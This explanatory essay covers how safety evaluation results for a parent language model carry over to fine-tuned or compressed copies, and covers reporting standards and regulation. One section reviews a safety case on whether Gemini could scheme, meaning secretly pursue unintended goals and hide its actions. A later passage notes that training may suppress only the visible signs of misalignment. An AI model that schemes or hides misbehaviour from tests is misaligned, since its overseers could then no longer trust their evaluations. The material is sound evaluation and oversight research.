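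The six fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B on mathematics and science multiplied the odds of a harmful reply by between 0.7 and 1.4. If the stranger's training had a similar effect, the copy's rate would be between 0.7% and 1.4%. The company measured 6%, which means odds more than six times the parent's. Even if the parent's true rate were 2.5%, the top of its interval, the multiplier would be about 2.5, still above the range for the six fine-tunes. So either the stranger's changes were unlike those fine-tunes, or the company's 100 requests are harder than the developer's 400. The company can check the second explanation by running its 100 requests on the parent, which would also measure the shift directly.

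Compressed copies need their own reference class. If the files show AWQ or GPTQ compression, the closest large comparison is Kadadekar's, in which the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points in seven of 11 such builds while text quality was maintained. That is 64%, with a 95% Wilson interval (a standard interval for small samples) of about 35% to 85%. A discount weight cannot represent the belief that a copy's refusal rate is more likely than not to have fallen by at least 10 points.

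Even that wide interval is too narrow, because the 11 builds come from only six parent models, and builds of the same parent tend to fail together. Counting each parent once gives four of six, with an interval from about 30% to 90%. The models have 1.2 to 7.6 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about larger models. The true share could be higher, because two more builds lost refusals along with quality, or much lower, because Kaya's builds showed no comparable losses.

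The company's own 100 tests of the copy matter more than the disagreement over the reference class. If every lost refusal became a harmful reply, a loss of 10 points would put the copy's rate of harmful replies at 11% or more. At exactly 11%, the chance of 6 or fewer harmful replies in 100 is about 7%, and at 21% it is about 1 in 30,000. Suppose the company treats all rates from 0% to 11% as equally likely if there was no large loss, and all rates from 11% to 69% as equally likely if there was one. The test results then reduce the probability of a large loss from 64% to about 2%. If the starting probability is 35% or 85% instead, it falls to 0.7% or 7%.

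The company may want to use a single shift to account for both fine-tuning and compression. Suppose it expects the copy's odds to be three times the parent's, with a 95% range from one third to 27 times. Before its own test, the company would estimate the copy's rate at 2.9%, with an interval from 0.3% to 25%. After the test, the estimate would be 5.6%, with an interval from 2.6% to 11.4%. The same calculation using only the company's 100 results gives an interval from 2.7% to 12.7%, so the parent's 400 results add almost nothing when the shift is this uncertain.

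Turner and colleagues applied shift terms to eight studies of an injection given to some pregnant women. Assessors compared each study with an ideal version of itself, then compared that version with the question they wanted to answer. They marked a plausible range for every bias they found, relying on their own opinions because the published research on bias gave only averages. The adjustment moved the combined estimate about 10% further from "no effect" and almost tripled its variance. Evaluators of AI models can measure shifts more easily, by modifying a parent model themselves and testing the result.

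### Taking the worst case over a few beliefs

Every method so far requires more precise beliefs than the company can honestly claim to have. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs, such as "I am 80% sure that the rate is below 0.1%". Many different priors fit that statement, and the analyst uses whichever one supports the safety claim least.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic version. The analyst is θ sure that the failure rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most some higher limit b. After n tests without a failure, the worst case puts all of the probability θ at exactly ε, because a lower rate would make the clean results easier to explain. It puts the rest just above b, because that is where a system that breaks the limit is most likely to pass every test. The confidence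 in the claim is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the company is 80% sure that the copy's rate of harmful replies is at most 0.1% and wants to claim that the rate is at most 1%. After 100 tests without a harmful reply, the company could be at least 91% confident in the claim, and after 400 such tests, at least 99.3% confident.

A single harmful reply would reduce the confidence to zero. The stated belief allows the whole 80% to be placed on a rate of exactly zero, and one failure rules that rate out, leaving only rates above the limit. To avoid this, the company would need evidence that the rate is above some very small number as well as low. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the same problem when predicting future failures. They attribute the zero to the analyst's beliefs,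 which were too weak to support the claim, rather than to an overly strict method.

This caution requires many more tests. In one of their examples, an analyst wants to be 99% sure that the next 46 requests will succeed. This takes 4,602 tests without a failure under a uniform prior, and 46,861 under a conservative prior that fits a few of the same beliefs. If one test fails, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. The method is also conservative only about the claim in question, because a prior that is the worst case for one claim may be quite favorable to another.

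### From winter driving to summer driving

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) use the method in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* to decide how much an old safety record should count in new conditions. For example, a self-driving car has handled many traffic scenarios in a city in winter without a failure, and its operator wants to make a claim about its safety in summer. They write that in practice people tend to either reuse such a record in full or discard it.

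They start with these beliefs:

- The analyst is 80% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in winter, and equally sure for summer.
- The analyst is 90% sure that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. This rests on the share of dangerous scenarios, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer.

The claim is that the summer failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the reported confidence in this claim is 84.4% with no winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Further winter driving adds less and less, because the analyst still has a 10% doubt that summer is no worse than winter. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

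These numbers are an illustration. With no winter record, only the summer tests matter, and the basic formula gives a confidence of 82.7% instead of 84.4%. The short paper leaves out the proof, so readers can't easily find the reason for the difference.

The second belief is a version of the "no worse than the existing system" argument, which Littlewood and colleagues developed in 2020 for cases where a new system replaces an old one or the same system moves to a new environment. Industry uses similar principles. Medical-device makers can argue that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, and some engineering standards accept a good record in use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues point out that these principles don't specify how much weight to give a judgement of "no worse" once new test results arrive.

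The company would have trouble holding the second belief because its model differs from the developer's, even if its conditions are similar. The car's software stays the same between winter and summer, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work. To be 90% sure that the copy is no worse than the parent, the company would need evidence that the stranger's fine-tuning and compression rarely do harm, which the reference classes don't provide. The company's own result of 6 in 100 makes the belief even harder to hold, unless its requests turn out to be harder than the developer's.

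### Attackers don't choose prompts at random

The calculations for software assume that demands arrive at random from an operational profile, the mix of inputs that the system receives in use. This assumption does not hold for someone trying to get harmful instructions out of a model, though it may be fair for traffic or for ordinary customers asking about their savings.

If each new prompt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 prompts has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. At 6%, the chance is 99.8%. The attacker can then reuse and share any prompt that works, and its success rate may be close to 100%. The difference between 1% and 6% matters for occasional misuse, but neither rate offers much protection against a persistent attacker.

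Attackers also undermine the "no worse" belief. In the driving example, that belief rested on dangerous scenarios making up a smaller share, and the weather determines that share. An attacker can make every prompt dangerous. Even if the copy is no worse than the parent on average, it may be much worse on the prompts that attackers discover after its release.

Test prompts are often not independent either. Salako and Zhao describe how software failures cluster because similar inputs tend to fail together. Suppose the developer made its 400 prompts by combining 20 jailbreak templates with 20 topics. If results within each template have a correlation of 0.5, the 400 prompts carry about as much information as 400/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or 38, independent ones. Even a weight of 0.1, which counts the 400 prompts as 40, would then overstate the parent's result.

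Salako and Zhao extend the conservative method to allow for doubts about independence. In some scenarios, passing every test then justifies less confidence than failing a few, presumably because a perfect record may only mean that the tests were too similar. Their extension can't predict what an intelligent opponent will try. The company could use the extension for a random sample of real customer messages and worst-case tests for deliberate misuse.

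### Judging the evidence in words

Some evaluators would rather avoid numerical weights. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind had argued that a scheming model would need both great skill at hiding its actions and an understanding of its own situation, and that DeepMind's tests showed Gemini lacked at least one. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, with little contact with DeepMind.

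The reviewers used confirmation theory to weigh the test results. For each claim, they asked whether the evidence would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They then rated the evidence as strong, moderate or weak confirmation, as mixed or neutral, or as disconfirmation. They considered separately whether the tests measured the right ability, whether the model really did badly on them, and whether the results would carry over to actual use.

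The reviewers judged the poor scores to be moderate confirmation that the model couldn't reliably do the hiding tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacked the skill to hide its actions in real use, where it might have tools, memory and access to other systems. They reached the same verdicts on the model's understanding of its situation. Nine of the 11 tests for that ability required the model to notice that it had to change a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the 11 as roughly three distinct tests.

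Barrett and colleagues decided against publishing numerical scores for these judgements because the underlying probabilities are highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlap. More importantly, the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results applied outside the laboratory. Adding up the scores more precisely wouldn't settle either question. The two reviewers who used the verbal method found that it made them examine the evidence carefully, but that the verdicts were "not directly useful".

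The central question of confirmation theory helps in the company's case, though. The parent gave 4 harmful replies in 400 before the stranger modified it, and it would have had the same score whether the stranger later trained it on recipes or removed its safeguards, so that result is not evidence about what the stranger did. It is evidence about the copy only to the extent that such changes are usually small. The company's own result, six harmful replies in 100, is over 350 times as probable at a true rate of 6% as at 1%. This is strong evidence against the claim that the copy still behaves like the parent, provided that the two sets of requests are equally hard.

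With verbal categories, two people can agree that some evidence is "weak" and still disagree about whether to release a model. Numbers at least let them check whether the disagreement matters. To keep the whole interval below 5%, the company would need to count more than half of the parent's tests. By Reznik's formula, that would be reasonable only if the copy's true rate were about 1.5% or lower. Someone who argues for accepting the copy would then have to explain why a model with a rate of 1.5% gave 6 harmful replies in 100. People can see that this is a poor argument without agreeing on an exact weight.

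### When to reuse, retest or discard a result

Each additional patient in a medical trial takes time and money and may receive a worse treatment, whereas another harmful prompt usually costs a fraction of a cent. If the company tests 200 requests and gets 2 harmful replies, the interval for the harmful reply rate is 0.3% to 3.5%, without using the parent's result. For simple refusal tests, running more prompts will often be cheaper than arguing about a discount weight. Borrowing makes more sense for results that are expensive to reproduce, such as studies with human volunteers, expert grading of biology answers, or software tasks that run for hours.

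The following rules apply to a claim about what the copy will do.

| What the company knows | What to do with the parent's result |
|---|---|
| The hashes match, and the settings and kinds of input are the same as in the test | Reuse it in full |
| The only change is one whose measured effects are small compared with the company's safety margin | Reuse it at a reduced weight and run a small test to confirm |
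| Somebody fine-tuned the model on unknown data | Retest, and use the old result only to plan the new test |
| Somebody changed the chat template, system prompt or filters | Retest through the system that customers will use |
| The same prompts give clearly different rates on the parent and the copy | Discard it as an estimate of the copy's rate |
| The test prompts were in the later training data | Discard it, and test with new prompts |
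| A provenance test doesn't support the named parent | Discard it unless other evidence establishes the link |

The second rule depends on the margin as well as the change. An 8-bit build that moves the rate by up to 3 points matters little if the company's limit is 20% and the parent model starts at 5%. The same build could use up most of the margin if the limit is 5% and the parent starts at 1%.

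The fifth rule needs a test for "clearly different". If the copy and the parent gave harmful replies at the same rate on equally hard requests, there would be about a 0.6% chance that at least 6 of the 10 harmful replies came from the copy's 100 requests. That chance is low enough to justify no longer pooling the results, but it doesn't prove that the stranger caused the difference.

Bad results should be discounted less than good ones. If the parent gave dangerous advice about a particular drug, an undocumented change is no reason to assume that the problem has gone, and the company should keep that prompt in its tests. The same applies after an attempted repair. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Littlewood and Wright on what to do when software fails a test and somebody fixes the fault. Keeping the failure in the record and assuming that the fix made no difference is more cautious than starting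 the count again from zero. If the company fine-tunes its copy to refuse the 6 requests that produced harmful replies, it should add the next test's results to the 6 in 100 until it has enough new evidence to show that the rate has fallen.

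## What should evaluators report, and which records should they request?

Suppose the company is deciding whether to use its 4-bit copy, and someone drafts the finding "The model is safe and gives harmful replies to only 1% of harmful requests." The 1% is the parent model's result. The company's own test of the copy produced 6 harmful replies in 100, and neither test covered ordinary questions. A reader also can't tell which files "the model" refers to, or what would make the finding out of date.

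### Wording a qualified finding

The company could write this instead, with invented settings and follow-up checks:

> On 1 October 2026 we tested the 4-bit copy whose file hashes are in the annex. We used the chat template from its files and a temperature of 0.7, without a system prompt or filters. The copy gave harmful replies to 6 of 100 harmful requests drawn at random from a pool of 5,000, so the 95% interval for its rate on that pool is 2.8% to 12.5%. The model card names a parent, and a provenance test with 1,000 text fragments supports that claim. The files show that somebody compressed the weights with GPTQ. We do not know who fine-tuned the model, what data and settings they used, which sample text GPTQ used, or whether there were other steps. We compared the copy's replies with the parent's on 1,000 customer questions and found no harmful difference. This sample had a 95% chance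 of including a trigger that appears in 0.3% of such questions, but only a 10% chance for one that appears in 0.01%. These results support an estimate of how often this copy complies with requests like those in the pool, but not claims about dangerous capabilities, other kinds of request or persistent attackers. We did not use the parent developer's result of 4 in 400. This finding lapses on 1 April 2027, or earlier if a hash changes, if we change the template, system prompt, filters or serving software, if we open the system to the public, or if we learn that the fine-tuning data contained our test requests.

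The second paragraph gives the basis for each statement about the model's history. The parent's name comes from the model card and has some support from a test, while the compression method comes from the files. If the uploader writes that the training data were recipes, the company should attribute this to the uploader until it has seen the data.

The third paragraph gives the size of the search, because "we found no trigger" could mean that the evaluators tried ten prompts or ten million. The expiry date is a matter of judgement. Even if the model's files don't change, customers start asking different questions and attackers find new methods.

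A company that uses a hosted model can't list hashes. It would have to report what name the provider gave for the model and on what date, and say that it could not check this. The finding should then also lapse when the provider announces an update or a monitoring test detects one.

### What STREAM requires

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for how developers report benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The checklist covers the quality of the report, not the test.

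At a minimum, the developer must say which versions of the model it tested, whether any was identical to the released one, and which safeguards were active. If it tested only other versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how their capabilities differ from the released model's. The developer could run the tested and released versions on the same benchmark or describe the differences in training. A brief qualitative description is also acceptable, so a developer could get full credit for writing that it expects little difference.

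The sample wording identifies two versions of a fictional model, Apex 2.7, by timestamps precise to the second. But one date has the day first and another has the month first, so a reader can't tell whether "1/11/2024" is in January or November. A hash would avoid this ambiguity. For a closed model, an outsider couldn't check a hash or a timestamp without the developer's help.

McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing with and without safeguards, and they note that the version without them does not always score higher. In two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards did better. Training the other version to stop refusing may have damaged its abilities.

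STREAM does not require a full modification history. Its closest requirement is that, for full credit, a report must describe the dataset used for any fine-tuning evaluators do for the test itself. Under STREAM, developers can handle confidential details by showing them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and publishing that party's statement. The same approach could also work for training records.

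Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the STREAM checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sixteen of the 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more reports, and the other seven were met by none. The best-documented test in each report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for o3, 11 of 23 for Opus 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the developers could not have written them to satisfy it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped to write the standard.

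None of the reports gave concrete conditions under which the developer would have reached a different conclusion. This problem is similar to the one in the last paragraph of the company's finding, because readers who don't know what would overturn a conclusion can't tell whether a later change has overturned it.

The review also shows why a report has to identify the test version as well as the model version. On a virology test with one correct answer per question, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's makers instead asked the models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Someone who read only the first result could conclude that o3 was no more capable than o1.

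In its published advice for outside evaluations, OpenAI recommends that evaluators who claim safeguards withstand attack describe the safeguard configuration they tested, how they tried to get past it, the software they used and how much effort they made. These details describe the served system better than a model name does, but evaluators usually learn the configuration from the provider.

### Safety cases that change with the model

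A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. For example, a company might claim that its customers will rarely receive harmful replies. Its evidence would be the results of a test on a random sample of customer messages, and its argument would be that future messages will resemble the sample.

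*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why methods from aviation and nuclear engineering don't transfer easily to AI. In those fields, engineers can usually certify a fixed design and keep the safety case unchanged until the design changes. The owner of an AI application may depend on a model that another company updates without notice, and so can't freeze the configuration that the safety case describes.

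One proposal consists of three connected tools. A "builder" would help developers write a safety case and update it after each round of design or testing. Regulators or accredited auditors would use a "validator" to check that the case is complete and the evidence authentic. A "registry" would store approved versions of the case so that oversight bodies could trace changes.

With automatic updates, the software could attach old test results to a new model. Each piece of evidence should therefore carry the hash of the artefact it describes, and the software should mark a claim as unsupported when the hash no longer matches. Even then, a validator could authenticate a test log but could not confirm a training step that nobody logged.

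### Asking the developer

Evaluators who work with a developer can ask directly about a model's modification history. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist" to answer. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR left some of the checklist's specific language out of the published report. Lucas Sato of METR said that none of the redactions affected its conclusions, but readers cannot verify this.

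Sato also agreed with a reader that the report should have specified which model METR tested. Sato said it was gpt-5-thinking, but that name does not identify a dated snapshot.

The practice continued with GPT-5.6 Sol, for which METR (2026) received access to the model, its raw reasoning, and updated answers to key claims from a longer questionnaire. METR has also published guidance on assessing the risk that developers lose control of their own systems, part of which covers how to analyse a developer's internal incidents and whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse misalignment. Evaluators need a training history to answer the second question, because a model that has stopped misbehaving in tests looks the same whether training removed the cause or only the visible signs.

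In late 2025, METR (2025) announced that it would assess risk for each company instead of each model. A company-level claim can remain valid through many model updates, but its scope must be clear. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". This wording covers later derivatives only if somebody measures their capabilities. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report, with access to some non-public material, and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion.

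Answers to a questionnaire are testimony, and they are useful mainly when the questions are specific enough to make a false answer risky. "Did you train on any of our test prompts?" is better than "Was the training responsible?", and "What is the hash of the file you started from?" is better still because the company can check the answer. METR's *Featured Research* page includes technical questions for frontier developers that others could adapt.

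Readers also need to know how hard an auditor tried to confirm the answers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification designed to hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. An auditor at the lowest level might accept a developer's training log as given, while one at the highest would need independent evidence that the log was complete. All four levels depend on access to the developer's private information, so they are of little use to a company whose supplier is anonymous.

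### Which records to request first

The table ranks records by the inferences they support.

| Record | What an evaluator could infer from it | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hashes of the tested snapshot, in the evaluators' signed report | The results describe these exact files | How anyone made the files |
| 2. Training log, with the data, settings, parent's hash and intermediate snapshots | What to test, whether test prompts were in the data, and how far to extend the results to new inputs | Whether the log is complete |
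| 3. Conversion log, with the program, version, settings and sample text | The compressed copy differs from the fine-tuned model only through the conversion | Whether compression weakened the refusals |
| 4. Bill of materials | Which parents, datasets and software to investigate | Whether the entries are true |
| 5. Logs of access and transfer | Who could have changed or replaced the files, and when | Anything done outside the logged systems |

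Evaluators should request model hashes first, because they are easy to compute and the other records can't be tied to a specific model without them. For example, a training log that doesn't give the finished model's hash could describe a different model.

The training log matters most for predicting behaviour on new inputs. The AI auditor that Egler and colleagues tested was far better at spotting harmful fine-tuning when it could read the training data. For a small fine-tune, the company could check the log by repeating the whole run. For a long one, it could start from an intermediate snapshot, train on the data listed for the next stage, and check whether the result is close to the next snapshot. The company shouldn't expect an exact match, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. If somebody had falsified one of ten stages, repeating three at random would have a 30% chance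 of including it.

When the company requests the conversion log, it should also request the uncompressed fine-tuned model, which it would need to check the log by repeating the conversion.

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a product. CycloneDX, a common format for software, has a version for machine learning. Its "pedigree" section can record a component's ancestors and the changes made to it, the history the company wants. But an uploader can leave the section empty and still produce a valid file, and Erfan and colleagues often found other fields blank. The list is still worth requesting because the company can use it to work out whom to ask next.

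Access logs are the lowest-priority record to request for a model that people can download. If the hashes from the test and the release match, the released files are the ones that were tested, whatever the log shows. Logs are more useful when the hashes differ or nobody recorded them. To make tampering visible, the software can include in each entry a hash of the previous entry, so that deleting an entry breaks the chain. The owner could still rewrite the whole log undetected unless an outsider had kept a copy of a recent hash.

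Some owners will refuse to hand over training data for commercial or privacy reasons. The company could then ask for narrower evidence, such as a third party's search of the data for the 400 test prompts. If the owner refuses that as well, the finding should include the refusal.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep up-to-date technical documentation covering the training process, the data and the results of evaluations. Regulators can request this documentation. For models that pose a "systemic risk", it must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Of these laws, the Act comes closest to requiring a modification history, but it does not require a step-by-step log or file hashes.

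Providers must also give some information to companies that build on their models. Most models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both duties unless they pose a systemic risk, so the company's parent model may well be exempt.

The person who fine-tuned the copy probably has no duties as a provider either. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines say that someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. For a parent with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, this gives

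6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A third of that, the threshold, is 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens takes about 4.8 × 10¹⁷, or 1/500,000 of the threshold. The modifier would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach it. A modifier who doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it uses a fixed threshold instead, but for a model of this size that is still about 700 billion tokens. Even a modifier who reaches the threshold has to document only the modification.

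Computing power is a poor guide to changes in safety because removing a model's refusals takes very little of it, and compressing or merging a model takes even less. *Silent Updates* adds that the threshold was written mainly for fine-tuning and leaves out many changes to a served system. The guidelines apply the threshold to providers of general-purpose models, although the paper places it under Article 25 of the Act, which concerns high-risk AI systems.

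The clearest European rule on retesting is in a voluntary code of practice, which developers can sign to show they comply with the Act. Signatories with systemic-risk models must update their risk report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training or access to new tools. If the developer makes the change on purpose, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed model. The code also requires signatories to keep earlier versions of their documentation for ten years after a model's release, which would let a regulator reconstruct part of the model's history.

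Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, over a hundred times as many as in the example. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in it. They must also explain how they decide when a modification is substantial, but the law leaves the decision to them. Developers that redact a published document must keep the full version for five years.

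New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, so it probably leaves developers similar discretion over which modifications count. Both laws are aimed at the largest developers and would not apply to the stranger who made the company's copy.

### Three triggers for disclosure

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty.

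A **capability trigger** would require the provider to evaluate the system again in full if a change moved benchmark scores by more than a set amount, significantly altered refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or introduced a new dangerous capability.

Under a **drift trigger**, the provider would update its documentation if the model's replies to a large set of prompts change by more than a specified amount, even if nobody knows whether the change is harmful.

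A **component trigger** would require the provider to record and disclose, within a fixed period, any change to a part of the served system, such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the tokenizer. This is the easiest trigger to apply, because the provider knows when it has changed a component and doesn't have to measure behaviour first. It would also cover changes that don't alter the weights, which most existing rules miss.

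Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. The cost is a serious problem for capability triggers, since the provider has to run tests to find out whether it must run more. A cheap drift test after every update could show when more expensive tests are worthwhile, although it might miss a rare but dangerous change.

The threshold also affects the cost. Suppose a provider must re-evaluate if the measured refusal rate falls by at least 5 percentage points, and tests each version on 400 newly drawn prompts. If the true refusal rate stays at 90%, chance alone would trigger a re-evaluation after about 0.9% of updates. With 50 updates a year, there is a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. A real fall of exactly 5 points would go undetected about half the time. Using more prompts would reduce both kinds of error but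 make every update more expensive to test.

Confidentiality concerns are harder to resolve for component triggers. Publishing the details of a weakened filter could help attackers, and publishing system prompts might help competitors. A provider could instead publish the date, the type of component and a hash of the new version, and show the contents to an auditor. Outsiders would then know that earlier results might no longer apply, without learning how to exploit the change.

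Providers could also game the triggers by keeping scores steady on the fixed prompts while behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though they acknowledge this would reduce the problem, not eliminate it. They also propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in the public interest, on conditions such as publishing their methods and notifying the provider. Without this protection, a provider required to disclose changes could still use its contract terms to stop anyone from checking.

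Customers can set their own triggers. Chishti and colleagues propose that a company using a hosted model write down minimum standards for each kind of risk and test every update against them. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of the database code must pass its tests, all structured output must be correctly formatted, and no code may contain a security fault. A failure blocks the update until someone reviews it. This works only if the provider keeps the old version available in the meantime. Their sample log entry records the model only by an undated name, "gpt-4-turbo", and a time.

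Abraham and Bucknall designed their triggers for hosted services, where one provider controls the system and a regulator knows whom to hold responsible. They leave open-weight models to future work. For a copy like the company's, a component trigger would have to apply to an anonymous uploader. The repository may be the most practical place to enforce it, and could refuse to list a derivative without its parent's hash and a conversion log.
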